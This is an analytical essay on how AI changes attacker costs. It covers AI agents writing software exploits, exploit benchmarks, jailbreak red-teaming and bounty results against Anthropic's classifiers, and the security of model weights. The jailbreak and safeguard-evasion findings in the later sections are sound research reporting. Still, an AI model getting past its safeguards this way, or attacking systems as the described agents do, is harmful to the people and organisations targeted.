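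A thief who uses a money mule loses something when the bank detects the fraud, because he has to recruit another mule before he can steal again. An attacker also loses something when his exploit is discovered, but the loss matters less if he has already used the exploit on everyone he wanted to rob. In August 2025, attackers began exploiting a zero-day in Oracle's business software, weeks before Oracle had a patch. In late September, a group using the name of the CL0P extortion gang emailed executives at numerous organisations and claimed to have stolen their data. The emails exposed the operation, but the attackers had already used the exploit on their targets, like the parallel thief in Schechter and Smith's model, who robs many victims at once.

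The penalty also depends on where the attacker looks for holes. In online search, the attacker probes a live system, and a wrong step may alert the defender and end the attempt. An attacker with a private copy of the software can search offline, where a failure wastes only effort and nobody sees it. The thief with a stolen password file also searches offline, since no website locks him out after a wrong guess.

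Odlyzko's comparison with road deaths helps separate the two parts of the condition on losses. Over the period he considered, Americans traveled 80% more while annual road deaths fell from 50,000 to 42,000, so the risk per mile more than halved. Society could have saved more lives with drastically lower speed limits or devices that constantly test drivers for alcohol, but people would not accept them. Those losses can't be recovered, but they are bounded, because one crash kills a few people at most and the total changes slowly from year to year.

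Bank fraud usually satisfies both parts, since a bank can reverse the transfer and the thief can take no more than the account holds. Espionage satisfies neither. In 2025, spies linked to China used malware called BRICKSTORM to break into technology companies and take intellectual property that may have included source code. The companies can't undo the theft. Charrier and colleagues warn that the spies could use the code to find new vulnerabilities in the companies' products and then attack their customers, so the damage may keep growing long after the companies expel the intruders.

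Attacks need to be visible because of how people decide what security to buy. In *Computer Security in the Real World*, Lampson (2004) observed that almost every system was still extremely vulnerable after thirty years of work on computer security. He explained that security is expensive and a nuisance, so people judge from experience how little of it they can get away with. There had not been much damage, so they decided they did not need much security. In *Usable Security* (2009), he added that people respond to the incentives they perceive and seldom even try to estimate the risks.

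Defenders can judge their security well from experience if they notice the attacks. Phishing reaches so many people that defenders soon notice a new campaign and can block it. All 90 of the zero-days in Google's count for 2025 now have patches, so defenders have also learned from attacks that were much harder to see. But Google could only count the attacks that someone detected. Routers and similar devices at the edge of a company's network usually can't run the software that companies use to spot intruders on their other computers. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in such devices in 2025 and think the true number was probably higher. A company that has never noticed an attack on its router may conclude that it has enough security even if an intruder is already inside.

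## What happens to attack costs when AI does the work?

AI has made it much cheaper to find vulnerabilities and turn them into exploits, at least for an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the software. This mainly lowers the attacker's fixed cost, F. It is less clear how much AI reduces the risk of getting caught on a live network. Defenders can run the same searches on their own products. Whether they gain more than attackers depends a good deal on how quickly they can fix what they find and get the fixes onto users' machines.

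### Exploits for the price of computing time

In January 2026, the security researcher Sean Heelan had AI agents write exploits for a vulnerability in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run a program, see what happens and try again. Heelan built his agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as he describes in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. The vulnerability was a zero-day, meaning it was previously unknown, and another of his agents had found it, so the models could not have learned an exploit for it from their training data.

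Heelan added modern mitigations and set six scenarios, which differed in the exploit's goal and in what the agent could assume. Depending on the scenario, the exploit had to open a command shell, write a file, or connect to a server the attacker controlled. The agents produced over 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios, and Opus 4.5 solved four.

Most challenges took less than an hour. Heelan capped each run at 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and a full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30, but the hardest task needed more tokens. GPT-5.2 had to write text to a file after Heelan had removed every QuickJS function for accessing the file system and turned on several defences against hijacking the program or starting another one. The agent succeeded after just over three hours and 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, but Heelan had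 four agents working in parallel and put the true cost closer to $150.

QuickJS is a much easier target than a browser. Heelan estimates that the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox have at least ten times as much code and are at least ten times as complex. The agents also used known gaps in the mitigations, as human exploit developers usually do, and did not find a general way to defeat any of them.

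Heelan nevertheless expects a group's ability to attack to become limited by the number of tokens it can buy, rather than the number of hackers it employs. He calls this industrialisation, and thinks a task must meet two requirements for it to happen. An agent must be able to search the possible solutions without human help, and be capable enough that spending more lets it search more of them. It must also have a fast, accurate way to check whether it has succeeded. Writing exploits meets both requirements. For example, QuickJS cannot normally open a network connection, so Heelan's checking program only had to wait for one. If a connection arrived, the exploit had worked, and no person had to judge the result.

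AI makes exploit writing a little more like password guessing, where Saltzer and Schroeder could count the attempts needed. More attempts produce more progress, though nobody can predict how many a particular exploit will take.

### Searching where nobody is watching

Heelan's agents searched offline and could crash QuickJS as often as they liked. Much of a real intrusion requires online search, where one mistake can expose the operation. Intruders have to get in, move between machines, keep their access and copy out data. They learn how the network is arranged only by acting in it. Heelan says his experiment provides less information about these tasks. He suggests watching whether companies manage to sell agents that run other firms' live systems, because those agents can also make mistakes they can't undo, such as deleting the main database.

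*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, took over the entire network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. However, the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The test shows that the model could find its way through a poorly defended network, but not that it could do so unnoticed.

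An attacker may not need to stay unnoticed for long. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article from the investment firm a16z, describes an attack investigated by the security company GreyNoise. On 31 August, a single operator directed a few hundred agents at a print-management server used by schools and offices. The agents built a test lab, wrote exploits for two vulnerabilities disclosed four days earlier, and broke into their first real victim in under four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

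The agents did the difficult work in their lab, where failures had no consequences. They went online with working exploits and a list of targets, and moved too fast for early victims to warn later ones. Schechter and Smith's parallel thief had to rely on fixed assumptions about everyone's defences to attack many targets at once. Agents may be able to adapt to each target during an attack, which would partly remove that limitation.

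### Why the lucky run is not the price

Heelan asked AI companies to test their models on hard targets such as Firefox and the Linux kernel, and to report what they spent even if they got no exploits. Three months later, Anthropic published results for several such targets. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They told each agent to look for a vulnerability and started it on a different file. One run found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash OpenBSD machines over the network.

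That run cost less than $50, while the thousand runs together cost just under $20,000. The smaller figure understates the attacker's cost because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. An attacker who paid for a single run would almost certainly have found something else or nothing.

The average run cost just under $20. Suppose an attacker wants this particular bug, only one of the thousand runs can find it, and he tries them in random order. He will pay for about 500 runs on average, or $10,000, and at worst the full $20,000. Ranking the files by how likely they are to contain bugs, as Anthropic did, should shorten the search. But Schechter defined the cost to break as an expected cost, so it has to include the runs that fail.

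The $20,000 also bought several dozen other findings, so an attacker who would accept any of them could pay less per vulnerability. But the bug that made the headlines only crashes machines, and controlling them requires a different vulnerability and a working exploit. The $20,000 also excludes the work of the people who set up the search and checked the reports.

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the model could write exploits for known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. They gave it 100 vulnerabilities, and it chose 40 that looked exploitable. It wrote exploits for more than half of those, each giving an ordinary user full control of the machine. One of the harder exploits, which combined several vulnerabilities, took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

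Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, turned vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 in the same experiment. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, which were to use it to secure important software under Project Glasswing.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that Anthropic had shown the public "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". Human reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but Anthropic had not said how often the unfiltered output flagged sound code as vulnerable. If a search produces thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them, and the cost of the search should include their time.

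### Two benchmarks

Benchmarks partly address that complaint because they count failures as well as successes. In May 2026, two groups published tests of whether AI agents could exploit known vulnerabilities. The two groups left different defences on.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested an AI agent on 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome. V8 kept every mitigation it normally ships with, including an inner sandbox that confines a corrupted program to one region of memory. The agent was given the patch for each vulnerability, which shows where the flaw is. Its goal was to run code of its own choosing in the V8 process. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares this to controlling one browser tab. Chrome's outer sandbox would still stand between the attacker and the rest of the computer.

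Mythos Preview reached that goal for 18 of the 41 vulnerabilities. None of the eight publicly available models did so in the main test, though GPT-5.5 succeeded once when it ran in OpenAI's own software. In the main test, Mythos Preview had three attempts at each vulnerability, at an average of $204 an attempt. All 123 attempts cost about $25,000, or about $1,400 for each vulnerability it exploited. That is about a seventh of the $10,000 Google offers to the first person who submits a working exploit for such a bug, although the agent started with a known flaw and its patch.

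The other benchmark, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), is larger and started with the defences off. It contains 898 vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. For each vulnerability, an agent received an input that triggered it and had two hours to turn that input into an exploit. Academics designed the test, but staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contributed, and Anthropic itself ran the trials of Mythos Preview.

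With the defences off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. Wang and colleagues then switched the standard defences on and had each agent repeat only the tasks it had solved. These are the results for the three most successful models, without and then with the defences:

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
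| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's. They stopped every exploit by the four weaker models.

In ExploitGym, as with OpenBSD, the cost of a successful run understates the cost of finding an exploit. GPT-5.5's successful runs cost $23 on average. But the model attempted all 898 tasks, at an average of about $35 each, so the full search cost about $31,000, or $259 for each of its 120 exploits. Only 21 of those exploits got past the defences, which brings the search cost to nearly $1,500 for each of the 21, not counting the second attempts.

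Mythos Preview broke into the target through a vulnerability other than the one it had been given in a further 69 cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Wang and colleagues didn't count these as successes because they were measuring how exploitable each particular flaw was. An attacker has no reason to care which flaw lets him in, so the official scores understate the danger to the program as a whole.

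### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues concluded from their tests that AI will weaken some defences much more than others. Friction works by making an attack slow or tedious, but a model doesn't tire and can work through tedious steps quickly, with many copies running at once. A hard barrier blocks a step no matter how much effort the attacker spends, unless the attacker finds another flaw. The researchers expect hard barriers to remain important.

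One of their examples of a hard barrier is KASLR, which puts the Linux kernel at a random place in memory each time the computer starts, so an attacker who has found a way to overwrite the kernel's memory doesn't know where to write. But the same tests produced nearly a dozen exploits that each chained two to four Linux vulnerabilities, and some got past KASLR. In the simplest cases, one vulnerability reveals where the kernel is and another lets the attacker change it.

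This is consistent with the definition, since the model did find another flaw. But it shows that a hard barrier of this kind adds only the cost of finding that other flaw. An extra bit in a cipher's key doubles the attacker's work, but an extra barrier in an operating system usually adds one more search, because the attacker can look for each vulnerability separately and keep what he finds. If AI cuts the cost of each of two vulnerabilities from $100,000 to $10,000, the barrier still doubles the cost of the attack, but the total falls from $200,000 to $20,000.

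A chain can also use flaws that defenders had thought too minor to fix. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes running Mythos Preview on more than fifty of the internet company's own code repositories. Earlier models had found many of the same bugs but usually stopped before connecting them. Mythos Preview could combine several low-severity bugs, the kind that sit in a backlog for years, into one serious exploit.

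In Anthropic's tests, the model found several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, which Carlini and colleagues credit to the kernel's layered defences. All the Linux exploits they report started from an account on the machine. An attacker with an account can run programs there, which probably gives him many more ways to find the next flaw needed for an exploit.

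FreeBSD, an operating system related to OpenBSD, fared worse. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old vulnerability in its file-sharing service and, without human help, wrote an exploit that let anyone on the internet take complete control of an affected server. The usual barriers happened to be missing, since FreeBSD does not randomise the kernel's location and the compiler had not put a canary in front of the memory that the attack overwrote. A reviewer reading the code might have assumed that the canary was there, and Anthropic's team says it might have done so too if the model had not written the exploit.

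The best evidence for hard barriers comes from Firefox. Researchers had escaped its sandbox several times by tampering with shared objects that the browser's privileged code relied on. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, its engineers stopped fixing these escapes one by one and made the objects unchangeable by default. When they later read the logs of their AI searches, they saw many attempts at the same kind of escape, which the change had blocked.

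The ExploitGym results don't show how much of a mitigation's effect is friction, because a defence that only slows an agent down would also reduce the number of exploits it finishes in two hours. Distinguishing friction from a hard barrier would require giving the agents more and more time with the defences on. Successes should keep coming if the defence is friction, but level off until the agent finds another flaw if it is a hard barrier. Wang and colleagues ran Mythos Preview for six hours, and it was still producing new exploits at the end, but they report that result for targets without the defences.

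Agents also sometimes got past address randomisation in ordinary programs by guessing part of the address. Randomisation was friction against those attacks, because the attacker only needed enough tries. Whether a defence is a hard barrier therefore depends on the target and on what else the attacker can do there, so classifying whole techniques, as Anthropic does, is too simple.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

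Mozilla made the most optimistic case in April, when it announced the 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had helped it find and fix in Firefox 150. An attacker could always spend months of expensive human effort looking for one bug that the defenders' automated tools had missed. If machines can find everything a human can, that advantage shrinks, because defenders can find the same bugs cheaply. Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, and it concluded that "the defects are finite". Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to win in the long run, but they warn that the transition "will be fraught".

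Anderson's imaginary product shows how both could be right. Brian, the defender, searched 10,000 times as long as Paddy, the attacker, and still almost certainly missed the one bug that Paddy found in a year. Suppose AI multiplies the hours of both by the same factor, k. Paddy then finds about k bugs a year. Brian finds any particular bug with probability 1 − e^(−k/100), so about ke^(−k/100) of Paddy's bugs are ones that Brian has missed:

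| k | Bugs Paddy finds | Share of all bugs Brian finds | Paddy's bugs that Brian missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 500 | 500 | 99.3% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

At first Paddy gains, because Brian is still missing most bugs. Paddy does best when both search 100 times as much as before. Beyond about 650 times, he is worse off than he was without AI, because Brian has found nearly all the bugs.

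This good outcome requires that the product gains no new bugs, that Brian can keep his 10,000-to-one lead in searching, and that his fixes reach every user at once. The argument also assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find. Real software doesn't fully meet any of these conditions, and much of the dispute is about how far it falls short.

Firefox is the closest thing to a test. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Of the 271 fixed in Firefox 150, it rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla usually bases a high rating on how the program crashes, without checking whether an attacker could use the bug, so the rating doesn't mean that anyone had an exploit. Most bugs rated high would only let an attacker take over a sandboxed process.

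Firefox still had bugs to find in autumn. According to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*, Firefox 159 fixed 167 vulnerabilities on 27 October, two weeks after the previous version, 108 of them high-severity. That total isn't comparable with older ones because Mozilla now publishes a separate notice for each memory bug it finds itself, where it used to group many under one. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain this change in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* and warn against judging security by such counts. Still, OpenAI claimed in November that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026).

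All of this is consistent with the claim that the defects are finite, since a finite number can be very large. New code adds bugs, and a better model can find old ones that its predecessor missed. Mozilla's case would be stronger if repeated, equally thorough searches of the same code found fewer bugs each time. Mozilla itself noted that its argument could fail if developers use AI to write code too complicated for people to understand, because the number of bugs may then grow as fast as the ability to find them.

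Keeping up the search is also expensive. Firefox's team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on fixing vulnerabilities, up from about 10% a year earlier (何, 2026, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*), even though Anthropic and OpenAI provide it with models for free. Google's Chrome team fixed a record 429 vulnerabilities in June. Most software makers have neither the staff nor the free models. Schneier and Lie worried particularly about medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banks. Mythos Preview is probably less effective on such unusual software without help, but an attacker who knows the field could provide that help.

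Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that others build on. TechRadar's *Navigating the 'new normal'*, an article by the founder of a security company, relays Anthropic's estimate that Project Glasswing had found 6,202 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects in about a month. Someone has to check each report and write a fix that doesn't break anything else. Cloudflare let Anthropic's model write some of its own patches and found that a few fixed the bug but quietly broke other code.

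### Ordinary routes and late patches

Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec thinks much of this debate is about the wrong attacks. In *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* (2026), he accepts that Mythos Preview is very good at finding bugs, but says most intruders don't need a new exploit. They use stolen passwords, phishing, exposed equipment and old, unpatched vulnerabilities, then move around easily because the internal network is poorly divided. He thinks the vulnerabilities that matter are the ones an attacker can reach "at a cost attackers are willing to pay".

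This is the work-averse attacker again. Exploits play a larger role in more recent data than Elze's emphasis suggests. The 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, an annual study of security incidents, found that attackers most often got into the organisations breached in 2025 by exploiting a vulnerability, according to The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*. This only partly contradicts Elze, because he counts known, unpatched vulnerabilities among the ordinary routes.

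New exploits are more attractive when a vulnerability gives direct access to money. A smart contract is a program that holds and transfers cryptocurrency, so a thief who breaks one doesn't need a money mule to move the funds. Cheng and colleagues tested models on copies of 12 contracts that thieves had exploited in 2026. Mythos Preview broke all of them and took $35 million in simulated funds, $15 million more than the next best model.

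Elze also thinks that AI makes it riskier to install patches late. Once a patch is published, attackers can find the hole it closes by comparing the new version of the program with the previous one. This used to take a skilled person days or weeks. Google's researchers pointed out in a November study, covered by Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, that an AI agent has far less to read when it makes this comparison than when it looks for an unknown flaw. They had found an attacker's server on which an AI system compared old and new versions of website software around the clock, wrote exploits for the holes that the patches had closed, and attacked sites that had not yet installed the patches, all without a human approving the attacks. Google said it had not seen attackers do this before.

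Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Many organisations can't. The Data Breach Investigations Report put the median time to finish installing a patch at 43 days, up from 32, while attackers needed about seven days to start exploiting a new vulnerability in 2025, down from 63 in 2018. In October 2026, details of two critical vulnerabilities in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, leaked before the patch was ready. Ezra and Zhang report that Amazon detected attempts to exploit them 12 hours before the fix came out.

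Even a well-run browser publishes some fixes before all its users receive them. The research organisation Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, the published changes to Firefox's source code, including fixes of this kind. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* reports that the model built working attacks on six versions of the browser released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks got through the sandbox, and each took between 12 and 48 hours to develop. Individual trials cost about $1,000. The test took place under prepared laboratory conditions, but the progress is striking. In May, the earlier GLM-5.1 had exploited only four of ExploitGym's 898 vulnerabilities with the defences off, and none of those four with them on. Cheng and colleagues predicted that month that models as capable as Mythos Preview would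 be widely available within six to 12 months.

Faster patching can close only part of the gap. Cloudflare has spoken to security teams that aim to install a fix within two hours of learning about a vulnerability, but they can't meet that target without skipping tests for whether the fix breaks anything if those tests take a day. Cloudflare recommends designs that stop attackers from reaching a bug, or that limit the damage, so that slow patching matters less.

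Mozilla has shortened the time between Firefox releases since September, and after Epoch AI's test it announced plans to stagger some fixes. Thomas explains in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that when Mozilla simultaneously publishes fixes for the sandbox and for the code that draws web pages, it gives attackers clues to both halves of an attack. If the fixes are staggered, an attacker who works out one bug from a patch has to find the other with less help. Mozilla had hoped in April to stop relying on the cost of exploits, but by the end of October it was looking for new ways to raise that cost.

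## How far do AI developers rely on attacker cost against human misuse?

AI developers rely heavily on attacker cost to prevent misuse. They train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters, but they expect some attackers to get through, so they try to make a successful attack take more work than most people will put in. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about one such filter, says that it may not stop every jailbreak but that the remaining ones "require far more effort to discover".

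A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works on nearly every request of a given kind, such as questions about biological weapons. Finding one is the fixed cost F in the attacker's calculation. After that, each question takes almost no effort, and if the finder publishes the jailbreak, others can use it without incurring F.

### Hours of expert work

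Testers usually measure that fixed cost in hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. AISI's red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, looked for a universal jailbreak that would make each model help with biological misuse. The first model took them ten minutes, because they could still exploit a publicly known weakness. The second took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to invent a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice to need far longer.

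Both models could be jailbroken. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours is also very cheap compared with software exploits. At $500 an hour, it would cost $3,500, while brokers advertise payments of millions of dollars for an attack on a phone. Few people have the skills of AISI's testers, so most attackers would pay more. But Schechter's cost to break is the lowest expected cost for anyone, and one skilled person can publish a jailbreak for everyone else to use.

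The seven-hour figure also applies to one of the most heavily defended kinds of request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), put the time at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Basic, publicly available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. AISI also compared models' scores on a science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance, so a developer can't expect a more capable model to resist attacks better by default. AISI concluded that protection depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into it.

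AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 and needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked. The six-hour and seven-hour figures come from different models and different kinds of misuse, so they don't show a trend.

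### What the bounties found

Anthropic has paid outsiders to search for jailbreaks for much longer. Its Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that read a conversation as it happens and block it if it breaks a written list of rules, the "constitution". *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large test, in which about 183 people tried to get a protected model to answer ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody found one, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

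Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, mostly for partial successes. That is about $20 an hour, which is poor pay for an expert, so the unclaimed top reward is only modest evidence that the jailbreak was worth more than $15,000. The prototype was also impractical because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a protected model to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. On the third day, Anthropic announced a $20,000 prize for a universal jailbreak. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people had by the end of the seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak that earned the prize. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. By Schechter's reasoning, the cost to break that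 system was no more than about $20,000.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report bounties of up to $25,000–35,000 on four later systems, again with eight questions. They count a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets at least half the detail of an unprotected model on more than five of them:

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Worked on all eight questions | Reported time to find one |
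|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

The times in the first two rows are for jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions, and those in the last two are for high-risk jailbreaks, so the 100 hours and the 30 hours aren't directly comparable.

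No one found a universal jailbreak in the final system during an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest result of the four because the system had the fewest high-risk jailbreaks per attempt. But it also had the fewest attempts, at 198,000. If high-risk jailbreaks turned up at random at the two-stage system's rate, that many attempts would produce one or none about half the time. Even at the rate of the first system in the table, the chance would be about 12%. The final system may well be harder to break, but one high-risk jailbreak is too few to tell by how much.

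The result for the two-stage system also depended heavily on who tested it. No bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The filters did become much less of a burden on Anthropic and its customers. The final system needs about 3.5% of the extra computing that the first one in the table needed, and it flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial. It can therefore run on every conversation, which the 2025 prototype could not.

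Jailbreaks can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested a model on hard science questions under two attacks of the kind that had defeated the older filters. The model normally got 74.2% right, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Such losses lower v, the value of a successful attack to the attacker, especially for novices, who can't tell which answers are wrong. But the gap between the two scores suggests that an attacker who keeps looking may find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

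Sharma and colleagues argue that partial protection is valuable if the attacker has to complete many steps. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. An attacker with an independent 60% chance at each step would get detailed instructions for all ten steps of a process only 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because, if it works on one step, it probably works on the rest.

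### Stealing the model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. An attacker who steals them can run the model on his own computers, without having to jailbreak it through the developer's filters. AISI reports that basic techniques can also cheaply remove a model's trained habit of refusing. The same applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Davies found them 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

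*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, applies cost-based security to this theft explicitly. It defines five classes of attacker by their people, time and money, and five security levels to match. A developer reaches a level if its systems can probably stop an attacker of that class:

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
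|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The budgets are upper limits for a single operation. The stronger attackers also have resources that money can't easily buy, such as legal protection from their own government and access to communications networks. According to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimates how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. Irregular is a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A developer therefore has to close or guard every route that the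 attacker it has chosen to defend against could use.

Developers' published policies aim mostly for the middle of the scale. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which it first applied to a model in May 2025, covered criminal gangs, corporate spies and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or state programmes that single out Anthropic. The attackers it covered are realistic in the sense used here, since Anthropic decided whom to plan for and published that decision.

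Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has reached the security level it aims for. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, could only estimate companies' current levels because the companies don't state them. SL5 is still being worked out. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in May 2026, describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the most capable states. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it.

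Nevo also warns that AI will strengthen attackers with fewer resources. This affects the whole scheme, because a budget is a good measure of an attacker only while the cost of an attack stays the same. If AI agents let a gang with $1 million do work that used to cost $10 million, the gang can attempt much of what RAND expected only from a state agency, and a developer at SL3 becomes less secure even though its defenses haven't changed.

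The theft of weights also fails the condition that losses be recoverable, since the developer can't retrieve or patch the copies. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to research ideas, some of which are even easier to steal because a person can pass them on in a short conversation.

### Computing power on both sides

Hours and dollars measure what an attacker spends now. To predict whether attackers or defenders will gain as models grow, researchers have compared how much computing each side needs. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared this across two families of language models, the largest more than a thousand times the size of the smallest. Most of the models performed simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email was spam. An attack program searched for a short string of text that would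 make the model misclassify an input it had previously classified correctly.

Howe and colleagues varied model size and the amount of computing used for the attack and for adversarial training, in which a developer attacks the model, then trains it on the attacks that worked. They counted the arithmetic operations used for the attack and for adversarial training, usually reporting each as a share of the operations used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

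Size alone didn't reliably make models harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model nearly every time and the largest less than 20% of the time, but on spam, a model more than 50 times larger was sometimes easier to fool. Adversarial training made models of every size harder to fool. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attacker's success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

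The attacker could win that ground back. Let D be the computing spent on adversarial training and A the computing an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. The results for a given model fit a curve of roughly this form:

A = cDᵇ

At every model size Howe and colleagues studied, b was less than 1, so when a defender doubled D, the attacker had to spend less than twice as much. If b were 0.5, the attacker would have to spend only 41% more, so the attacker gains when both sides double their spending. But c rose with the size of the model, and Howe and colleagues think that if this continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually cost more than defending it.

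However, the defender spends D once, while this attacker spends A again on every input. In one case, the defender spent 0.001% of the pretraining compute on adversarial training. An attack that used a tenth of that amount on each input succeeded half the time before the training and less than 10% of the time after it. An attacker who ran it on more than ten inputs would have outspent the defender. A universal jailbreak removes the defender's advantage, because the attacker searches once and can reuse the result on any number of inputs.

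Defenders can also use extra compute while the model is in use. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more time to reason before answering. They gave the models no adversarial training. They measured the attacker's effort in units that depended on the attack, such as the length of the input or the number of tries. In most tests, attacks succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. They also found settings where longer reasoning didn't help, and new attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

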